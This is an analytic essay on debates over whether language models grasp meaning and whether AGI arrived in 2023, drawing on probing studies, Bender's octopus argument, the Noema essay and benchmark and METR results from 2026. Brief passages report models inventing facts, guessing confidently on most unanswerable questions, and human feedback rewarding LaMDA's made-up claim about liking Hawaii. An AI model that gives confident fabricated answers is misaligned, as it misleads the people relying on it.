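Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that they could use a probe to estimate the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama-2, a Meta language model trained on ordinary text. They took this as evidence that the model had learned more than "superficial statistics".

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, a much cruder tool. These give each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to appear near it, and ignore word order and context. On the same set of nearly 40,000 places, they accounted for 50–59% of the variation in coordinates, compared with 88–91% for Llama-2. Similar vectors for individual Wikipedia articles did as well as Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model. Llama-2's advantage came mostly from putting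 places in the right country, and no method was good at ordering places within a country. So a successful probe doesn't by itself show that a model contains a map. Barenholtz leaves open what experiments that edit a model's activity might show.

This weakens some claims about world models, but it doesn't help Bender's argument much. If simple counts of neighbouring words can partly predict a city's location, then linguistic form carries a good deal of information about where things are.

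Drożdż and Heilbron tested whether language models can track where objects are in a story. They generated short narratives in which characters carry up to four objects between up to four places, and compared the probabilities a model gave to correct and incorrect final locations. Many of the models were "base" models, with no human feedback after pre-training, so they were close to the text-only learner that Bender and Koller had in mind. People, who had 40 seconds to read each story, scored 79.3% when choosing between locations. Scores in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and had reached human level by 410 million.

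The models could also do this when invented words replaced the names of the objects, so they could not have relied on familiar facts about where such objects belong. A model can therefore keep track of an object without information about what it is. Bender could reply that this is what she means by form without meaning. Whether she is right depends on how much of meaning consists in the relations the model tracks.

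### Meaning as a web of relations

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that a large part of a concept's meaning comes from how it relates to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. "Unicorn" means something although there are no unicorns to point at, and much of what people know about unicorns is how they relate to horses, horns and legends. If this is right, one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell whether it has meanings, because inspecting its training data can't settle the question.

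The disagreement has a precedent in Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference and its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the octopus argument works if meaning is only reference, but that there is a case for LLMs grasping meaning if it includes something like Frege's sense.

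Bender and Koller had considered a similar view in 2020. Admirers of statistical methods like to quote Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Bender and Koller replied that he meant use by people doing things in the world, which is much more than a word's distribution in text.

A web of relations also has to attach to the right things. A subway diagram with no station names might fit more than one city, but it fits fewer as it gains detail. Some philosophers have similarly suggested that a close enough match between a model's internal structure and the world could give the model's states content. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that this idea appeals partly because it seems to answer the octopus argument. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* points to semantic structure shared by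 systems that learned separately from different kinds of data, and concludes that grounding may not need sensory training. I find this suggestive, but shared structure shows only that text could be enough to get the relations right. Whether those relations are enough for meaning remains open.

### Models that train on more than text

Current models rarely fit the first step of the argument, because companies also train them on images, human feedback and the results of running code. In a May 2026 Medium post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender (2026) says that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not a hypothesis, and that the argument about meaning is in the 2020 paper. She grants that models trained on images and text arguably meet that paper's definition, though in an "extremely thin way".

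This is consistent with what she and Koller wrote, since their conclusion was only about systems that learn from form alone. But it means the argument no longer shows that current models have no access to meaning. The remaining claim is that they have very little, and the 2020 definition gives no way to measure how much. The description "without any reference to meaning" is also hard to apply accurately to a model that meets the definition even slightly.

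The kind of training probably affects how thin the link is. A captioned photograph connects the word "bear" to what bears look like, but provides little information about what someone wants when they shout it. Human feedback provides more, because a rater judges whether a reply gave people what they wanted. But that feedback is a crude signal, and in LaMDA's case it rewarded a made-up claim about liking Hawaii.

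The link is much thicker for code. Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub without ever being shown what any of them does, and argued that it couldn't learn to execute a program. They conceded that some of those files contain tests pairing inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to interpret these would have partial grounding. A model that writes programs, has a computer run them and learns from the results gets a lot of that kind of evidence. Most of a program's meaning is what it does when it runs, so calling the link "extremely thin" seems wrong here.

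*polly wants a better argument* criticizes the use of the argument to dismiss all LLMs, including those that meet the argument's own criteria for grounding. Bender has contributed to this. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes her and Hanna as writing that LLMs "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". The word "only" doesn't fit well with what she granted a year later. The claim about communicative intent is separate, because a system could recover what a user wants without wanting to convey anything itself.

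### Definitions and tests

The *Noema* essay attributes to critics the view that a statistical approach can't produce true understanding "without explicit symbols". When Bender and Hanna reached that sentence, Bender objected that her claim is about learning from form alone, not explicit symbols. She assumed that the authors had ignored the 2020 paper until Hanna pointed out that they link to it in a remark about models trained "purely on language". Bender said that this phrase was also wrong and should have been "purely on linguistic form", because for her a language includes its meanings.

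Bender's complaint is fair. Marcus advocates explicit symbols, but adding them would not help the octopus in her thought experiment learn what words mean. Searle and Harnad originally raised their concerns about programs that manipulate symbols.

Even without the misreading, Bender and Agüera y Arcas would have trouble settling the matter. He asks for a test that distinguishes real understanding from fake. She argues from a definition, under which a system that never had access to meaning can't understand, so its good score shows only that the test can be passed without understanding. She can therefore reject his tests as measuring something else, and he can reply that her distinction is irrelevant because it makes no observable difference.

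Parts of her argument can still be tested despite this definition. Whether a network can infer unstated facts from text is an empirical question, and the Othello work helped to answer it. Recovering a speaker's intent can also be tested, at least in part, by seeing whether a system responds to what the speaker wanted in an unfamiliar situation, as in the bear example.

Bender debated whether LLMs understand with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on 25 March 2025 at the Computer History Museum in California. Bubeck had argued, as lead author of a 2023 paper, that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. According to CHM's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that the claim that LLMs understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, including open training data. Without that, sensible output may show only how closely a system models its training data.

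Bubeck didn't base his case on test scores either. He said benchmarks don't show understanding, and that one has to probe a system in conversation to see how deep it can go. He also said understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". Bender uses almost the same phrase about the coherence of machine text, to warn that readers see something that isn't there. Bubeck suggested that people ask whether a chatbot has helped *them* understand more, and ended by calling LLMs both parrot and spark, on a continuum.

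*Large language models have learned to use language* is closer to Agüera y Arcas's view, because it judges language ability by performance. Its example is a five-year-old who uses language very well but can't draw a parse tree, a diagram of a sentence's grammar. This is a good reply to linguists who want models to conform to a theory of grammar, but it doesn't answer Bender, who would say that the child has things to communicate and has learned words among other people.

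Bender also does not think that people have to pass the test she sets for machines. People often ask her how they can know that she isn't a stochastic parrot herself, and she has decided not to talk to anyone who won't take her humanity as an axiom. Someone who wants the same test for everyone will see a double standard. Bender answers that the burden of proof lies with whoever makes the extraordinary claim, and that nobody needs to prove that people mean what they say.

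## Whether AGI arrived in 2023

In the *Noema* essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig focus on the range of things that models can do rather than on understanding. They argue that this breadth makes a system an AGI and that mistakes don't disqualify it. They admit that the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. But they say only a superintelligence would be free of every flaw, including those people share, and they call that "a whole other project".

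They cite ENIAC as a precedent. Its users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, so it could do kinds of calculation that earlier machines couldn't. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, but still a general-purpose computer.

### Five kinds of generality

The essay lists five ways in which the models of 2023 were general. They could write about any topic covered online and do many kinds of tasks, from summarising to customer service. Some handled images, audio or video as well as text. They conversed in dozens of languages. They could also follow instructions, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig consider the most important of the five.

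Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use "taking instructions" to mean in-context learning, which is doing a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no further training. For example, they invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate", and suggest asking a model for some. Deep Blue could only play chess, and even a network trained on several tasks can only do what its engineers had in mind. With in-context learning, a user can describe a task that no engineer thought of. Hanna objected that the usual name for doing this without examples, "zero-shot learning", hides the enormous amount of pre-training behind it. That is true, but the pre-training didn't include the equiantonym task.

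It is harder to say when a system becomes general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems, then argue that general intelligence is continuous. To support the claim of continuity, they cite Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who showed how a test can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰, which is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 35% when it is 0.9 and 90% when it is 0.99. If the test gives no credit for partly correct answers, the model seems to learn arithmetic suddenly, even if p improves gradually.

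The two statements are compatible if the way people get a system to do a task changed abruptly while its performance improved gradually. But earlier language models could also learn from prompts, though less well, so on this reading nothing special happened in 2023. Agüera y Arcas now seems to accept this and to place the arrival of AGI before 2023. He told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." Musser's article, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), describes the first LLMs as general though "barely articulate".

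### Multiplication, a hostile witness and a car

The essay's boldest claim is that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, perform competently at "pretty much any information task" that meets three conditions: people can do it, it "can be posed and answered using natural language", and performance on it can be quantified. Marcus and Davis called this "obviously not so". Three of the tasks in their reply show how much the claim depends on these conditions.

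Five-digit multiplication meets all three. For example, 48,317 × 62,954 is 3,041,748,418. Rounding gives the first digit, and 7 × 4 = 28 gives the last. The middle digits depend on up to 25 single-digit products and the carries between them. Carries run from right to left, but a model that answers immediately has to write the digits from left to right. Marcus and Davis wrote that a nine-year-old could do such sums better than an LLM.

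So the claim failed in 2023 on multiplication, a task that clearly counts, at least for a model working alone. But paying users of ChatGPT could already have it write and run a short program to do the calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can fairly count this, since their list of tasks includes calling on other services. Multiplication is no longer a good objection, because chatbots now run code routinely and can do far harder mathematics. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

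Lawyers use language to cross-examine hostile witnesses, but it is doubtful that anyone can quantify how well they do it. A good cross-examination might extract an admission or stop before the witness can repair the damage, and the verdict depends on much else. If the third condition, quantifiable performance, excludes this task, the example doesn't refute the claim, but it does show how much skilled work the claim leaves out. If a panel of lawyers rated the transcripts, the task would count, and Marcus and Davis were probably right that the models of 2023 would have done badly. How today's models would do is uncertain, though recent evidence on tasks that need judgement isn't encouraging.

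Driving is easy to score, for instance by crashes per mile, but it consists of moving the wheel and pedals, so it falls outside the claim. Marcus and Davis raised it against a broader standard for AGI. Researchers now compare the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers, but the cars use a system built for driving, so their record is weak evidence about whether a chatbot is general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig do say that frontier models can "in principle" handle any sense or kind of movement, though in 2023 that was a prediction.

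Melanie Mitchell questioned restricting AGI to information tasks in a 2024 essay in *Science* on the term's contested meaning. She noted that people had narrowed the term to "cognitive" tasks, but that many who study biological intelligence doubt that cognition can be separated from bodily and emotional experience. If they are right, leaving out driving removes part of what "general" was supposed to cover.

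### Did they lower the bar?

Marcus and Davis measured the models against criteria that Marcus drew up in 2022 after consulting Legg and Ben Goertzel, two of the people who coined the term AGI. The criteria require flexible intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. By that standard, the *Noema* essay lowered the threshold for AGI, and Legg seemed to agree.

But Legg's own work doesn't give a clear place to put the bar. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They gave an agent π the score

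Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K in general. It also has no threshold at which an agent becomes an AGI.

A month after the *Noema* essay, Legg and colleagues at DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", a framework that rates a system's breadth and performance separately. They classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", their lowest level for general AI. This is close to a compromise, since it means the models of 2023 were general but not yet very good. Agüera y Arcas made a similar distinction in 2026, when he complained to Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence or want to know whether a system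 is conscious. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, so a system could also be general but mediocre.

The reliability objection still applies under this compromise, because "competently" is a claim about performance. Marcus and Davis wrote that models couldn't reliably count, follow the rules of chess or avoid making things up, among other things. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say models that pass law and medical exams are "of course not fully qualified" to practise, partly because companies tune them to the kinds of questions in the exams. Many of a lawyer's tasks are information tasks, so this is hard to reconcile with the claim of competence at "pretty much any" such task.

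Marcus and Davis also thought it illogical to say that models had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI, since nobody can know which parts matter most until AGI exists. If AGI turned out to need planning with a detailed model of the world, the most important part might still be missing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could answer that generality is the most important part by definition, but the claim would then be much less informative, because it would give no idea of how much work remains. Later developments don't fully support either side. Companies improved the models a great deal without replacing them with symbolic systems, but they relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Reinforcement learning could be seen as a refinement of the existing models or as one of the parts they were missing.

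Two other arguments in the reply are weaker. Marcus and Davis say that graphics chips and the World Wide Web also turned out to be useful for things their inventors never planned, and nobody calls them AGI. But an LLM can attempt a new task when someone explains it in English, and a graphics chip can't. Marcus and Davis also say that if LLMs were AGI, everyone would use them for everything. But a general intelligence doesn't have to be the best tool for every task, just as people have general intelligence and still use calculators.

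### Why people disagreed

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig offer four explanations for the reluctance to say that AGI had arrived: healthy scepticism about tests, ideological commitment to other theories of AI, devotion to human or biological exceptionalism, and worry about the economic consequences. Bender and Hanna pointed out that the list assumes AGI exists and omits the possibility that the claim is false. The essay gives its evidence before the list, so the argument isn't simply circular. But critics' motives have no bearing on whether they are right, and the reliability objection fits none of the four explanations.

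The essay's distinction between prescriptive and empirical criticism is more useful. A prescriptive critic says that an AGI must pass a test and also be built in a certain way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that the test should be enough, and if it isn't, people should improve the test. An empirical critic says that a certain method won't work, and a system built with that method proves the critic wrong if it passes a well-made test. Marcus has made both kinds of argument, but the multiplication example is simpler than either, since it is only a claim that the models failed.

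Bender and Hanna complained that the essay's many tasks are mostly one task under different labels. To support this, they cited the computational linguist David Schlangen, who distinguishes describing a task in words from specifying it with a set of inputs and expected outputs. The *Noema* essay only describes its tasks, so readers can imagine whatever test they like. That criticism of the list is fair, but the complaint about labels is less convincing, because using one procedure for many purposes is what makes a system general. ENIAC, for example, was a general-purpose computer even though all it did was carry out instructions. Agüera y Arcas now suggests that predicting language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

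Bender also said that nobody can test an "everything machine". She and Hanna had made this argument in a paper led by Deborah Raji, inspired by a children's book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. A benchmark's finite set of questions can support a conclusion about a larger set if the questions are a fair sample, but no one has a list of all possible tasks to sample from. So a benchmark can't prove that a system can do everything. The *Noema* claim can still be tested, since a counterexample can count against it, as multiplication did, but the words "pretty much" make it unclear how many counterexamples would refute it.

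The disagreement about economics is partly political. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig want people to admit that AGI exists and then debate who benefits. Bender answered that announcing AGI when it doesn't exist confuses that debate, and Hanna said that nobody should build it. In "The Myth of AGI", Bender and Hanna describe AGI claims as cover for abandoning the existing social contract.

### The evidence of 2026

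In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence, and cited success on the Turing test as part of the evidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal. In a longer version of the reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), they accused Chen and his colleagues of redefining AGI. They also argued that behaviour can't settle the question, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In the 1960s, for example, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons succeeded with new photographs too, but nobody concludes from this that they could reason flexibly about people.

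Their best example compares how people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. This is a good reason to care about mechanism. But as with BERT, the difference showed up in behaviour once someone used a better test, in this case one that measured confidence as well as verdicts. A better test would probably reveal a difference in the pigeons' behaviour too.

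Later results have made part of the reply out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down AI's proofs of some open mathematical problems, saying that the AI was quickly recombining known techniques and that the problems might be merely obscure. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It also released Astra that month. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society notes, neither man said what he meant by AGI.

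The most relevant evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. A system has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence against the claim that such models can't cope with novelty. It also partly answers the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from much less data. Astra learned these environments quickly, but only after training on a vast amount of data. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that even a perfect score isn't proof of AGI.

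Quattrociocchi and colleagues had also said that LLMs struggle with long tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimated the length at which models fail half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025 and, on new tasks with checkable answers, as much as 27 hours by November 2026. That is enormous progress, but models that still fail half the time on tasks of that length aren't reliable at them.

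The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which probably explains much of the gap. The *Noema* condition about quantifiable performance partly allows for this gap. But METR's staff could score the designs, so the task arguably met all three conditions, and models three years newer than those in the essay still failed it.

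Language models also still make things up, some far more than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A month earlier, the firm had reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So the objection Marcus and Davis raised in 2023 still applies to one of the most capable models available, but LLMs don't have to guess as often as Astra does.

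None of this shows that the models of 2023 were AGI, because they couldn't do most of it. But their successors improved as quickly as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could have hoped, which makes the ENIAC comparison look better. Their prediction about how people would remember 2023 looks weaker so far, since Brockman suggested that people may look back on the time of Astra's release as when AGI was created.

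### A society of agents

Agüera y Arcas has moved on to how AI systems work together. In March 2026, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, called the idea of a single, titanic machine mind "almost certainly wrong". In September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, wrote that AGI may arrive "through societies of agents" that can do more together than any one model. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes their description of an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude", a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. He also reports their view that a well-organised group can often outperform a single, nominally smarter model.

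Read literally, this places AGI in the future, which contradicts the 2023 essay's claim that it had already arrived. The term may have its stronger, popular meaning here, which Agüera y Arcas complained about to Musser. The two ideas are compatible if one separates breadth of ability from level of ability. A model that can follow almost any instruction can take almost any role in a group, so the generality he claimed for single models in 2023 would make such a society possible. He also never said the work was finished. In an interview with Poggio Lab at MIT, he discussed AI's unsolved problems and how researchers might solve them.

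There is already some support for the idea. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. The agents ran on an internal model more capable than Astra, and Astra helped formalise and check the result. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also show how much the software around a model can affect its performance. But the idea makes it harder to say what an AGI claim is about. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could point to ChatGPT. If the general intelligence belongs to a changing collection of models, tools and people, a test has to specify which collection it is testing and whether the people in it are doing the part that the models can't.
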